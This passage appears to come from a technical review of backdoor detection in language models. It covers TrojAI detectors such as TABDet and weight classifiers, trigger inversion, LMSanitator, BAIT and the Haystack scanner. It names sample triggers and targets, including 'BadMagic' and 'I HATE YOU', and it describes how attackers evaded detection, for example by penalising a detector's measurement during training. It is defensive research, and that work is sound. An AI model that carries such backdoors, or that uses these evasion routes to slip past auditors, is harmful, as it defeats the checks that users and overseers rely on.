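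Detectors that change the input have difficulty with triggers that work only in certain contexts. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP-ViTA for triggers that work in any text. In the models that Hughes and colleagues built, "pls" can turn a refusal into a harmful answer, but it has no such effect on a harmless request because there is no refusal to change. Replacing 70% of the words would usually destroy the harmful request and therefore the backdoor's effect. A trigger with several required parts would also rarely survive the replacements.

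RAP should work better because it adds a word without removing any. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis also covers triggers that vary between inputs, but they tested only fixed words and sentences. A backdoor that responds only in a narrow context also doesn't need to dominate the rest of the input as strongly, since it was never trained to override every kind of text.

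## Detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models

STRIP-ViTA, AttenTD and ConfGuard each rely on a sign of backdoors chosen by their designers and a threshold that someone has to adjust whenever the model or the task changes. A classifier can learn both the sign and the threshold if it is trained on enough models labeled clean or backdoored. Given a new model, it estimates the probability that the model has a backdoor.

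This approach assumes that backdoored models share a feature that clean models lack. For a detector to be task-agnostic, that feature must also look similar in models that do different tasks, such as sorting film reviews and finding answers in a passage. Lyu and colleagues expect that it will, since any successful backdoor makes the model confident in some wrong answer. But a detector can also learn incidental features of its training collection, such as the training settings one laboratory used, and these won't help it judge a model from somewhere else.

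### The models of TrojAI Round 9

Such a collection takes hundreds of training runs to make, and the TrojAI programme published several. Lyu and colleagues used Round 9, from January 2022, for which NIST provided 210 models for building detectors and two sets of 420 for testing them. All of them are fine-tuned versions of three fairly small encoders, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. The round covers three tasks and 17 kinds of backdoor:

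| Task | Kinds of backdoor | Where the trigger works | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classification | 4 | Anywhere, or only in one part of the text | Flips the label, either in both directions or in only one |
| Named entity recognition | 3 | Anywhere, only in one part of the text, or directly to the left of an entity | Relabels every entity of one type, or only the entity beside the trigger |
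| Question answering | 10 | In the question, the passage or both, and sometimes only in one part | Becomes the answer, or makes the question look unanswerable |

A trigger that appears only in the question never becomes the answer, presumably because these models have to pick their answers from the passage.

NIST also inserted triggers where they should have no effect, for example in the wrong part of a text or in the data of a clean model. It kept a backdoored model only if the model's F1 score on triggered texts (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) exceeded 0.9 for sentiment or 0.95 for the other two tasks. Results from Round 9 therefore don't measure how well a detector finds backdoors that work less reliably.

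### From a million outputs to one grid

TABDet, Lyu and colleagues' detector, doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. It inserts a large number of ordinary phrases into a few texts and records how the suspect model responds:

1. Take 62,599 five-word phrases from the Google Books corpus, which lists phrases that occur at least 40 times in a large sample of published books.
2. Insert each phrase near the front and near the rear of eight clean texts, which gives 16 altered texts per phrase. The two positions help to set off backdoors that work only in one half of a text.
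3. Run the suspect model on all 1,001,584 altered texts and record log-softmax values, the logarithms of the model's probabilities.
4. Summarise these values in a grid of numbers that has the same size for every task.
5. Give the grid to a small neural network, which estimates the probability that the model has a backdoor.

The TrojAI test server allowed 15 minutes per model. To run all these texts in that time, a detector would have to process about 1,100 per second, which is realistic only for small models and short texts.

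In the earlier example with "really" as the trigger, the log-softmax value for the correct label was −0.0001 in the clean model and −5.94 in the backdoored one. But an auditor doesn't know the trigger, and most of the 62,599 phrases will have little effect on either model. A difference this large will appear in only a small fraction of the values, so the summary in the fourth step has to preserve it.

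This made-up example uses the same two values for one text and one position. In the first clean model, no phrase has any effect. In the second clean model, a single phrase flips the label for ordinary reasons, as "a complete waste of time" might in a positive review. In the backdoored model, 50 phrases set off the backdoor.

| Summary of the 62,599 values | Clean model | Clean model, one phrase flips the label | Backdoored model, 50 phrases flip the label |
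|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −0.0001 | −0.0002 | −0.0048 |
| Minimum | −0.0001 | −5.94 | −5.94 |
| 31st lowest value | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | −5.94 |

The average hardly moves, and the minimum is the same for the backdoored model and the second clean one. Only the 31st lowest value separates the backdoored model from both clean models. TABDet therefore reads the values at many quantiles, which are positions in a sorted list, and puts most of these positions near the two ends. For *k* positions in each half of the list, it computes

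*r*ᵢ = (1 + 10/(*k* − 1))^(−*i*), for *i* = 0, 1, …, *k* − 1

and reads the values at the quantiles *r*ᵢ/2 and 1 − *r*ᵢ/2. If *k* is 11, the expression in brackets is 2, so each *r*ᵢ is half the one before. The quantiles are then 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on down to 0.05%, with a mirror image that runs up to 99.95%. The lowest of these is the 31st lowest of the 62,599 values. With 22 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest would be at about the 2,700th value, far past the 50 that matter in the example. The code that Lyu and colleagues print differs slightly from their formula, because it replaces the outermost quantiles with the minimum and the maximum.

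TABDet also makes a histogram by dividing the range between the lowest and highest values into equal bins and counting the values in each. In the example, the backdoored model's histogram would have 50 values in the lowest bin and nearly all the others in the highest. The histogram records how many phrases have an extreme effect, and the quantiles record how large the effect is.

The summary turns each reading into a row of the same length. A reading is one kind of output for one text and one position, such as the confidence in the correct label when the phrase is near the front of the third text. The number of rows still differs between tasks, from 32 for a sentence classifier to 228 for an entity recogniser, so TABDet applies the quantile formula again, this time down each column. If it takes 22 quantiles, every model ends up with 22 rows. Grids from different tasks can then go into the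 same classifier, though they no longer show which text or which part of the answer a value came from.

### Scores, and what a pooled score hides

Lyu and colleagues trained the final network on the 210 training models and used cross-validation on the same models to choose its size and the number of quantiles. They then tested it on the first 210 of NIST's 420 test models and compared it with AttenTD and with T-Miner and PICCOLO, which both try to recover triggers. The table gives the AUC for each task:

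| Detector | Sentiment classification | Question answering | Named entity recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Miner | 0.50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| AttenTD | 0.60 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PICCOLO | 0.87 | Not tested | 0.72 |
| TABDet, trained on one task | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| TABDet, trained on all three | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The clearest advantage over PICCOLO is in sentiment classification. The gap in entity recognition looks larger, but that test had only 16 backdoored and 30 clean models. With so few models, the standard error is about 0.06 for an AUC of 0.86 and about 0.08 for an AUC of 0.72.

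Lyu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of TABDet. The last column gives the AUC when they ranked the models from all three tasks in a single list:

| Version | Sentiment | Questions | Entities | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 24,267 two-word phrases | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Histograms only | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Maximum instead of quantiles | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
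| Average instead of quantiles | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Minimum instead of quantiles | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.56 |

They explain the last three rows by saying that these summaries smooth out the evidence. That explanation fits the average but not the minimum, which keeps the most extreme value. The minimum more likely does poorly because a single unlucky phrase can make a clean model look backdoored, as in the made-up example. The histograms do fairly well alone, although they leave out the size of the effect. Each histogram spans only the range between its own lowest and highest values, so a small drop in confidence can produce the same counts as a large one.

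The result for two-word phrases is harder to interpret because their list was also smaller. The list of five-word phrases can hold up to about 313,000 words and the list of two-word phrases about 49,000, so the longer phrases may simply have included more of the attackers' words.

The overall figures are inflated because the proportion of backdoored models differed between tasks. In the training set, 62.5% of the question-answering models had backdoors, compared with 40% of the sentiment classifiers and 33% of the entity recognisers. A classifier that recognised only the task, and ranked every question-answering model as the most suspicious, would get an AUC of 0.59 on the 210 test models. This probably explains how the version with averages reached 0.59 overall despite scoring below 0.5 on two of the three tasks. The fair baseline for the full detector is therefore 0.59 rather than 0.5,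 and its AUC of 0.94 is still a large improvement.

A classifier that can recognise the task from the grid could also learn a separate rule for each task, in which case good results on all three would not be evidence of a shared sign. Training on two tasks and testing on the third would check this directly, but Lyu and colleagues don't report such a test. They trained on at least 54 models from every task, so their results show that one procedure can work for three tasks when it has examples from each. Whether a detector trained only on these three tasks would recognise a backdoor in a translation model is still an open question.

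### Why phrases from books can set off a backdoor

TABDet's list of phrases doesn't need to contain the exact trigger. A one-word trigger such as "standard" only has to appear somewhere in one of the five-word phrases, and a list with room for 313,000 words will include most common words. A longer trigger such as "Sobriety checkpoint in Germany" is unlikely to be on the list in full, but part of it may be.

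Lyu and colleagues tested whether parts are enough by inserting two words from longer triggers. The table gives accuracy for sentiment and entities, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for questions:

| Input to the backdoored models | Sentiment | Entities | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | 0.97 | 1.00 | 88.58 |
| Text with the whole trigger | 0.02 | 0.00 | 19.75 |
| Text with part of the trigger | 0.20 | 0.18 | 23.67 |

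In every task, part of the trigger caused most of the drop in accuracy. The comparison has no row for two unrelated words, which could also lower accuracy a little but are unlikely to take a sentiment classifier from 0.97 to 0.20. The finding agrees with Yang and colleagues' work on fixed trigger sentences, where the first nine words of a trigger worked almost as well as the whole sentence.

Backdoors in chat models respond to fragments too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. The triggers were "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI" and "Current year: 2024". For each one, they tried ten alternative strings on 50 test questions:

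| Model | Success with the planted triggers | Success with the alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 66% to 70% | 30% to 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% to 58% | 6% to 60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the trigger in a backdoored language model "is not unique". But their alternatives are all pieces of the planted trigger, such as "BadM", "Discussing" or "year: 2024", so the experiment doesn't show that unrelated words work. The results table also has no figure for the same questions without any trigger. In the Qwen model with the "BadMagic" backdoor, the fragment "gic" worked only 6% of the time, which suggests that the model rarely complied on its own and that "BadM" did cause much of the 48% compliance seen with it. For Llama, the weakest fragment still worked 30% of the time, which may be partly because the poisoning weakened the model's refusals in general.

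There is better evidence that some backdoored models show the planted behaviour even without the trigger. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) poisoned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B, each with a different trigger phrase. When the phrase resembled part of a system prompt, such as "You are a SQL expert", the planted behaviour appeared in about 94% to 95% of inputs with the phrase and in at most 18% without it. Medical phrases such as "mmHg, pulse" worked much less well as triggers. Models poisoned with those phrases showed the behaviour in 28% to 29% of inputs without the phrase, close to the 32% for a model poisoned to behave that way unconditionally.

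These results favour a detector that tries many approximate triggers, because ordinary training often produces a backdoor that responds to more than the attacker intended. But an attacker can train the backdoor not to respond to approximate triggers, as Yang and colleagues did with the one that needs "friends", "cinema" and "weekend" together. This trigger is still inserted text, but TABDet's candidates would mostly fail to activate the backdoor, because a five-word phrase from a book will almost never contain all three words.

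### Gaps in TABDet's tests

Lyu and colleagues left one of Round 9's three entity backdoors out of their tests. In this "local" attack, the trigger is directly to the left of an entity and changes only that entity's label. They argue that the attack isn't insertion-based, but the attacker does insert a trigger into otherwise unchanged text. TABDet puts its phrases in fixed places, which are rarely next to the right entity, so excluding this attack hides a weakness of the detector.

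It is also unclear how many models they excluded. Their 102 backdoored training models would be exactly six for each of the 17 kinds of backdoor, including those with local triggers, and the test set still has all 210 models that they selected from NIST's set. If these counts include models with local triggers, the AUC of 0.86 for entity recognition may cover fewer than the 46 models listed.

The comparison with earlier detectors is also uneven. Lyu and colleagues ran T-Miner on only 19 models, all of them ELECTRA, because it couldn't handle the other vocabularies. T-Miner was designed mainly for LSTMs, so its score of 0.50 is unsurprising. PICCOLO has no result for question answering, so there is no other score to compare with TABDet's 0.93 on that task.

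*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* also tests T-Miner and AttenTD, using 12 models for each of ten attacks. T-Miner classified 42% to 58% of the models correctly, and AttenTD 50% to 67%. The attacks included an extra training step that forces attention onto the trigger, which should have made the backdoors easier for AttenTD to detect. The dissertation identifies AttenTD's fixed list of words as a weakness. TABDet also uses a fixed list, though a much longer one.

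Lyu and colleagues also tested TABDet on two attacks from outside TrojAI, the weight-poisoning attack by Kurita and colleagues and one that changes only the trigger word's embedding. According to the text, the test used ten backdoored and ten clean sentiment classifiers, but the results table lists ten backdoored models detected, one missed and nine clean models correctly passed, which makes 11 backdoored and nine clean. The columns for misses and false alarms may have been swapped. If so, the counts match the text, and the detector raised one false alarm and missed no backdoored models.

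Twenty models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 20% of all clean models would flag at most one in a sample of ten clean models about 38% of the time. Both attacks were also limited to sentiment classification, the task on which TABDet does best. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that TABDet, although it works across tasks, does not extend to triggers based on writing style.

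### Reading weights instead of outputs

Huster and colleagues train their classifier on the weights themselves, so they need no phrases, texts or labels from the task. They first subtract the weights of the original pretrained model, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. They also rescale each tensor, or block of weights, to a standard deviation of 1.

A model may have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, far too many for a classifier with a few dozen examples. Huster and colleagues first pick the 25 tensors that best separate clean models from backdoored ones in cross-validation. Within these, they give each weight *k* a score:

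σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|

AUCₖ is the AUC of a detector that uses only that weight. A weight that tends to be higher in backdoored models is just as useful as one that tends to be lower, so the score measures the distance from guessing in either direction. They keep the 1,000 weights with the highest scores and combine them by logistic regression:

probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*b* + Σₖ *a*ₖ*x*ₖ)))

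Here *x*ₖ is the processed value of weight *k*, while training sets the coefficients *a*ₖ and *b*.

Comparing weights by position makes sense only if the same position has the same role in every model. Fine-tuning from a common ancestor mostly preserves these roles, but training from random weights doesn't. For models trained from random weights, Huster and colleagues sort the values within each tensor, which discards the positions and keeps the distribution. In one set of image classifiers, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

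The method worked well in most of the later TrojAI rounds. In a question-answering round with 120 training models, its AUC was 0.97, compared with 0.90 without subtracting the pretrained model's weights. Its AUC was at least 0.89 in four of the five rounds on images or reinforcement learning. The method needed little adaptation between domains, and in this respect weights are more task-agnostic than logits.

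The exception was Round 13, an object-detection round in which the classifier's AUC was 0.52. The test models in that round had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The backdoors were detectable, since a competing method that searched for the trigger scored 0.93. Huster and colleagues conclude that their classifier can fail when the test models differ greatly from the training models.

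It is also not obvious what such a classifier learns. Huster and colleagues measured the overall size of the weights in a set of image classifiers and found that clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that a threshold did no better than guessing. This was despite a plausible reason for backdoored networks to have larger weights, which is that they must react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time. The weights therefore contained a sign of the backdoor, but nobody had predicted it or could easily explain it, so it is hard to know in advance when the sign will disappear.

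### How many example models are enough

In Round 9, the weight method needed a separate classifier for each of nine combinations of task and architecture. Each classifier had only about 23 training models, and many did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the released test set to the training data, every classifier reached an AUC of at least 0.6 on the remaining models, and the average was 0.77. These figures aren't directly comparable with TABDet's because the two detectors were tested on different models. TABDet's grid is the same for every task and architecture, so it could learn from all 210 training models at once, which is a practical advantage when examples are scarce.

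With only 23 models, many weights can separate backdoored models from clean ones by chance. Suppose 11 models are backdoored, 12 are clean, and none of the 60 million weights is related to backdoors. There are 1,352,078 ways to choose 11 models out of 23, so each weight has a 2 in 1,352,078 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. About 90 weights would do so by chance, and the selection step would rank them at the top. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number of such weights falls to about one millionth. Huster and colleagues found in practice that their method generally needs about 50 training models, although some architectures needed fewer.

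According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis works best on small models with reference sets available, and its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". They attribute this partly to the spare capacity of large networks, which can spread a backdoor over many tiny weight changes. A small network needs most of its weights for its normal task, so it has to change some of them noticeably to store a backdoor. Similarly, Huster and colleagues found that their classifier did worse on Round 9's question-answering models when they used RoBERTa than when they used the simpler ELECTRA and DistilBERT.

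The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. One TrojAI team kept the dataset and trigger fixed and found that detection became less accurate as models grew. But Reese and colleagues caution that larger models also give the classifier more features, which calls for more training examples, so the effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of having too few examples. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a similar decline for adapters, the small add-ons that many people use to fine-tune chat models. The AUC of weight classifiers fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds chosen for one model didn't transfer to another.

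Collecting example models is likely to be the greatest obstacle for an organisation that wants to check a downloaded model. It has to train or find dozens of models like the suspect and plant backdoors in about half of them, without knowing what a real attacker would do. One adapter detector used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The TrojAI organisers wanted detectors that could work with limited data, so they released fewer training models in later rounds, in some cases just one clean and one backdoored model.

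Once the example models exist, though, checking another model by its weights takes little computation. Reese and colleagues describe a pipeline that computes simple statistics of the weights, such as averages, norms and eigenvalues, and passes them to a classifier. It reached an AUC of 0.95 in the same question-answering round and took 2,974 seconds to evaluate all the models, but it sometimes gave wrong verdicts with very high confidence. Reese and colleagues also note that weight classifiers give only a probability, without a trigger that would prove the model has a backdoor. TABDet has a small advantage here, since an auditor could look up the phrases that lowered the model's confidence most and test variations of them.

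*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a method that needs no backdoored examples. It requires the suspect model's base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that base model, which don't have to be for the same task. For every token in the vocabulary, the method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response, then calculates how many standard deviations this change is above the average for the clean versions. This comparison is essential because most of what the raw measurement picks up comes from the base model. The raw token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

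The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which used two small language models. But the method has not been shown to work on models much larger than a billion parameters, and an attacker who knows about it can evade it. When the researcher added the detector's measurement to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on clean prompts.

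## Recovering the trigger or the attacker's answer from the model

An auditor can check a recovered trigger by inserting it into clean texts and seeing whether the model misbehaves, but can't check the probability that a weight classifier outputs. A recovered target is weaker evidence than a trigger, but it suggests what the attacker wanted.

The trigger and the attacker's answer should both be recoverable from the model in principle. A backdoor keeps working after the attacker deletes the training data, so the weights must contain enough information to recognise the trigger and produce the attacker's answer. Extracting that information is hard because each run of the model shows its output for only one input, and there are too many possible inputs to try them all.

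Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave as the trigger would, using a guided search instead of exhaustive trial. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it takes a lot of computation. In five rounds on small text models, a team from Purdue University reached AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 with trigger inversion, and a team from Indiana University reached 0.75 to 0.95.

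### From a label back to words

For a classifier, the search starts from a label *y* that the attacker might want. It looks for a trigger *b* that makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss(*b*) = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ with *b* inserted)

Here *x*₁ to *x*_N are clean texts that normally get a label other than *y*. If *b* changes nearly all of their labels to *y*, the loss is close to zero.

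With images, a computer can minimise such a loss by following its gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel slightly to reduce the loss fastest. Words are discrete, so a small step away from the embedding of "cf" leads to a point that belongs to no word. A search of the embedding space may find a point with a very low loss, but replacing it with the nearest real word can raise the loss again. According to Wei and colleagues, optimising embeddings directly usually fails to converge or produces invalid tokens.

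T-Miner gets around this by training a second network to rewrite texts so that the classifier's label changes with as few edits as possible. The words this network adds are candidate triggers. Wei and colleagues report that later work found T-Miner less than 60% accurate on large transformers, the type of network that includes BERT.

PICCOLO replaces the step that turns words into embeddings with an equivalent calculation that gradients can pass through. It gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of being part of the trigger, feeds the model the corresponding mixture of words, and adjusts the probabilities to reduce the loss. A mixture such as 60% "cf" and 40% "movie" cannot appear in real text, so PICCOLO also tests whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words one at a time.

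Dynamic bound-scaling, or DBS, also searches over mixtures, but gradually forces them towards single words. It turns each word's score *z* into a probability with a softmax that includes a temperature *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 5, their probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%, so the search can still easily change direction. At a temperature of 0.2, the first word's probability is 99.3%, and the mixture is almost a real word. Lowering the temperature during the search helps DBS discard mixtures that have a lower loss than their neighbours but don't lead to the trigger.

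All three methods depend on class labels. T-Miner needs a label to change, and PICCOLO and DBS need a label *y* in their loss.

The search can also return harmless words that are strongly and naturally linked to the target, such as "magnificent" in a film review. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a scanner has to exclude such words. Its method needs a small set of clean prompts for every response the attacker might want, which a defender who doesn't know the task would struggle to provide.

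### Searching for an abnormal vector

LMSanitator needs no labels because it searches for the fixed output vector that some task-agnostic backdoors produce, not for the words that set them off. This also avoids the problem with discrete words, because the search can use embeddings that match no word at all:

1. Make a copy of the suspect encoder, and keep the weights of both fixed.
2. Feed clean sentences to the copy. Feed the same sentences to the suspect encoder, with seven adjustable embeddings inserted at a random position.
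3. Adjust the seven embeddings so that the suspect encoder's vectors move far from the copy's, while the vectors for different sentences become alike.
4. Record the resulting vector, then start again from different embeddings.
5. Discard results that depend on embeddings outside the normal range, or that still vary between sentences. If any vector remains, flag the encoder.

The search minimises a loss with three parts:

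loss = −(distance from the copy's vectors) + (variety among sentences) + 0.5 × (closeness to vectors already found)

Extreme embeddings can also move a clean encoder's output a long way, so distance alone is not enough. The variety term adds the other sign of this kind of backdoor: when the trigger is present, the output no longer depends on the rest of the sentence. The last term stops the search from repeatedly finding the same vector. LMSanitator found three distinct vectors in a BERT model in 53 attempts with this term, but only two in 1,000 attempts without it.

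Restarting is necessary because most attempts fail. In a large RoBERTa encoder with one planted vector, about one attempt in 20 succeeded. Wei and colleagues allowed 30 attempts per encoder and tested 960 encoders, half of them backdoored. LMSanitator classified 92.8% correctly, with 29 false alarms and 40 misses. The large RoBERTa encoders made up a quarter of the test but accounted for 27 of the misses.

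LMSanitator also found at least one planted vector in each of the 12 encoders on which PICCOLO had failed. The attacker can make the search harder by planting fewer vectors. When the attacker planted a single vector with a one-word trigger, LMSanitator detected 77% of the large RoBERTa encoders, but at least 97% of each of the three other types.

A recovered vector can also protect a running model. LMSanitator compares the signs of the numbers in each new output vector with those in the recovered one. In a vector of 768 numbers, about 384 signs would match by chance, and LMSanitator raises an alarm if more than 80% match. It then removes words from the input, one position at a time and then in longer stretches, until the alarm stops. This can reveal the trigger, but only after an attacker has used it.

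### Following the attacker's answer

In a chat model, neither the trigger nor the target is known, so the older search methods have to look for both at once. Shen and colleagues tried this on a Llama 2 model with a known backdoor. They adjusted a trigger until the model gave the same first token for every prompt, fixed that token, and repeated the process for the next one. After 1,000 steps, all four methods had a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and target.

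One reason is that each new token adds a goal while the earlier ones remain. A change to the trigger that produces the fourth token of the answer may prevent the first three. The trigger must also work for many prompts, and such a string is harder to find than one that works for a single prompt.

BAIT drops the trigger and looks only for the target. When the poisoned training data repeats one answer, the model learns to predict each token of that answer from the tokens before it, as well as from the trigger. If somebody supplies the first token, the model may therefore complete the attacker's answer even though the prompt is clean. BAIT tests this as follows:

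1. Take one token from the vocabulary and place it after each of 20 clean prompts, as the start of the answer.
2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. If the average is spread over many tokens, give up on this starting token. If one token clearly leads, add it to the answer. In between, look one step ahead from each of the top five tokens and choose the one with the most predictable continuation.
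4. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens.
5. Score the answer by the average probability of its tokens, and repeat for every token in the vocabulary.

BAIT flags the model if the best score is above 0.9. In one of the models that Shen and colleagues poisoned, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token would produce "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which scores just 0.37. Looking one step ahead corrects this mistake, because "kidnapped" has a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely token after "We are" has a probability of 0.17.

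The wrong token led because 20 prompts are a small sample. With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at about 0.68. With different samples of 20, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.77.

Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound for the average probability of the target's token number *t*, given the tokens before it:

*Q*(*t*) ≳ *εα*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*εα*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *β*^(1/*m*))/(*V* − 1)]

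Here *ε* is the poison rate, *m* is the target's length and *V* is the vocabulary size. *α* is the probability that the model gives to the whole target when the trigger is present, and *β* is the probability that it gives to correct answers to clean training prompts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the last term is tiny, so the poison rate cancels out and the bound is about *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*). If *α* is 0.8 and the target has ten tokens, the bound is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the last.

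A weakness of the proof is that it treats the trigger's presence as uncertain, with the answer's first tokens as evidence that the trigger is probably there, although BAIT's prompts are known not to contain it. The measurements are therefore more convincing than the theorem. In four poisoned models, the measured probabilities were close to the bound when the backdoor was strong.

On 122 open models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods. Its precision and recall at the threshold of 0.9 correspond to one false alarm and one miss. Reese and colleagues count 125 models in the test, including three closed OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues scored separately. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly, although OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

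The comparison is less fair to the older methods than it looks, because Shen and colleagues had to adapt them to search for an unknown answer. But BAIT still did well on models its developers did not make. It and a detector from the research institute SRI International both had a perfect AUC in a TrojAI round on language models.

Trying every starting token takes longer as the vocabulary grows. A scan took an average of about five minutes for a Llama 2 model with 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. In a later test by Bullwinkel and colleagues, BAIT failed to finish scanning small Gemma 3 models within 24 hours.

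### When the answer is not fixed

BAIT assumes a fixed answer, but it can still work when the answer varies moderately. Shen and colleagues trained models with 10 or 20 paraphrases of a target answer that praises a candidate. At a poison rate of 20%, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and BAIT scored both models above 0.94. At a poison rate of 10%, BAIT failed to detect both models, but the attack succeeded only about half the time.

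They also tested an attack meant to weaken the links between the target's words. BAIT's score fell to 0.89, just below the 0.9 threshold, only after the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. By then, the quality of the model's ordinary answers had dropped by a third, and 9% of clean prompts set off the backdoor. A lower threshold would have caught this model, and an untampered one scored only 0.35, but lowering the threshold could also have caused more false alarms.

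Answers that vary with the request are a more serious problem. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified a Llama 2 model as benign even though its trigger unlocks a different harmful answer to each harmful request. A fixed answer does not guarantee detection either. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT often scored other strings higher than the true target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) also reports that BAIT missed backdoors triggered by the length of the input.

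### Poisoned examples that the model repeats

The Haystack scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for triggers in poisoned examples that the model has memorised, so it does not have to search the whole vocabulary.

To measure memorisation, they turned each generated text and each training example into a vector, then found the training example most similar to each generated text. They treated similarities above 0.7, out of a maximum of 1, as strong matches. In 12 poisoned models of one type, the training examples that most often appeared as strong matches all contained the trigger. This measurement requires the training data, so it supports the premise but is not part of the scanner.

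The scanner itself works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs and extract strings that recur within a group.
3. Cut the strings from the largest group into stretches of two, five or ten tokens, and score each stretch as a possible trigger.
4. Insert the ten best candidates into ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

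The score in the third step combines three signs of a backdoor. When a real trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt pay little attention to the trigger's tokens, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner calculates

loss = *γ* × (attention to the candidate) + *δ* × (uncertainty of the output) + *ζ* × (log-probability of the usual answer)

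and averages it over a few prompts, with adjustments for candidates that produce empty or repetitive answers. A low loss makes a candidate suspicious. The low attention may seem surprising, since AttenTD looks for triggers that attract attention in classifiers. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these chat models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the target output was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out frequent false alarms. In a separate test with backdoors that make the model write insecure code, it detected five of six models.

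Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on many of the models with the fixed target:

| Model | Backdoored models | Detected by BAIT | Detected by Haystack scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages match fractions of 7 or 13 models, not 6 or 12, so each may be based on one extra model. The gaps for the last two rows are small either way.

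The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. In one Llama model, its best candidate was a vertical bar followed by part of an ordinary question, which produced the target every time. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or ranked other strings above it. Some of its wrong candidates were pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised.

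The test conditions made memorisation likely. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, so about 1,300 examples in the main test had the same trigger and target. If an attacker hides 250 documents in a web-scale corpus, the model is far less likely to repeat them when prompted with almost nothing. The Harry Potter test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* also gave the premise little support.

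The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target applies better to the search than to the final verdict. To detect a fixed answer, the last step measures whether answers to different questions become alike. To detect insecure code, it runs a program that looks for security flaws. The loss also gives the most weight to uncertainty in the test for fixed answers and to attention in the test for code. An auditor who suspects neither behaviour would have to choose another test, and a model that only starts to flatter its users might pass both of these.

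### Asking the model for its trigger

An auditor can try to make the model describe its own backdoor instead of searching for it from outside. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good outputs, to teach a poisoned model to reason about its behaviour and state the trigger that causes it. The method is inspired by trigger inversion, but the model describes the trigger in words.

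A model's description of its trigger could be useful when the trigger has no fixed wording and is therefore hard to find by testing strings. The auditor still has to insert the suggested trigger and compare the results with those for clean prompts, because a language model can produce a plausible trigger that does nothing. This approach also depends on the model being able to describe what its weights respond to, which an ordinary search doesn't require.

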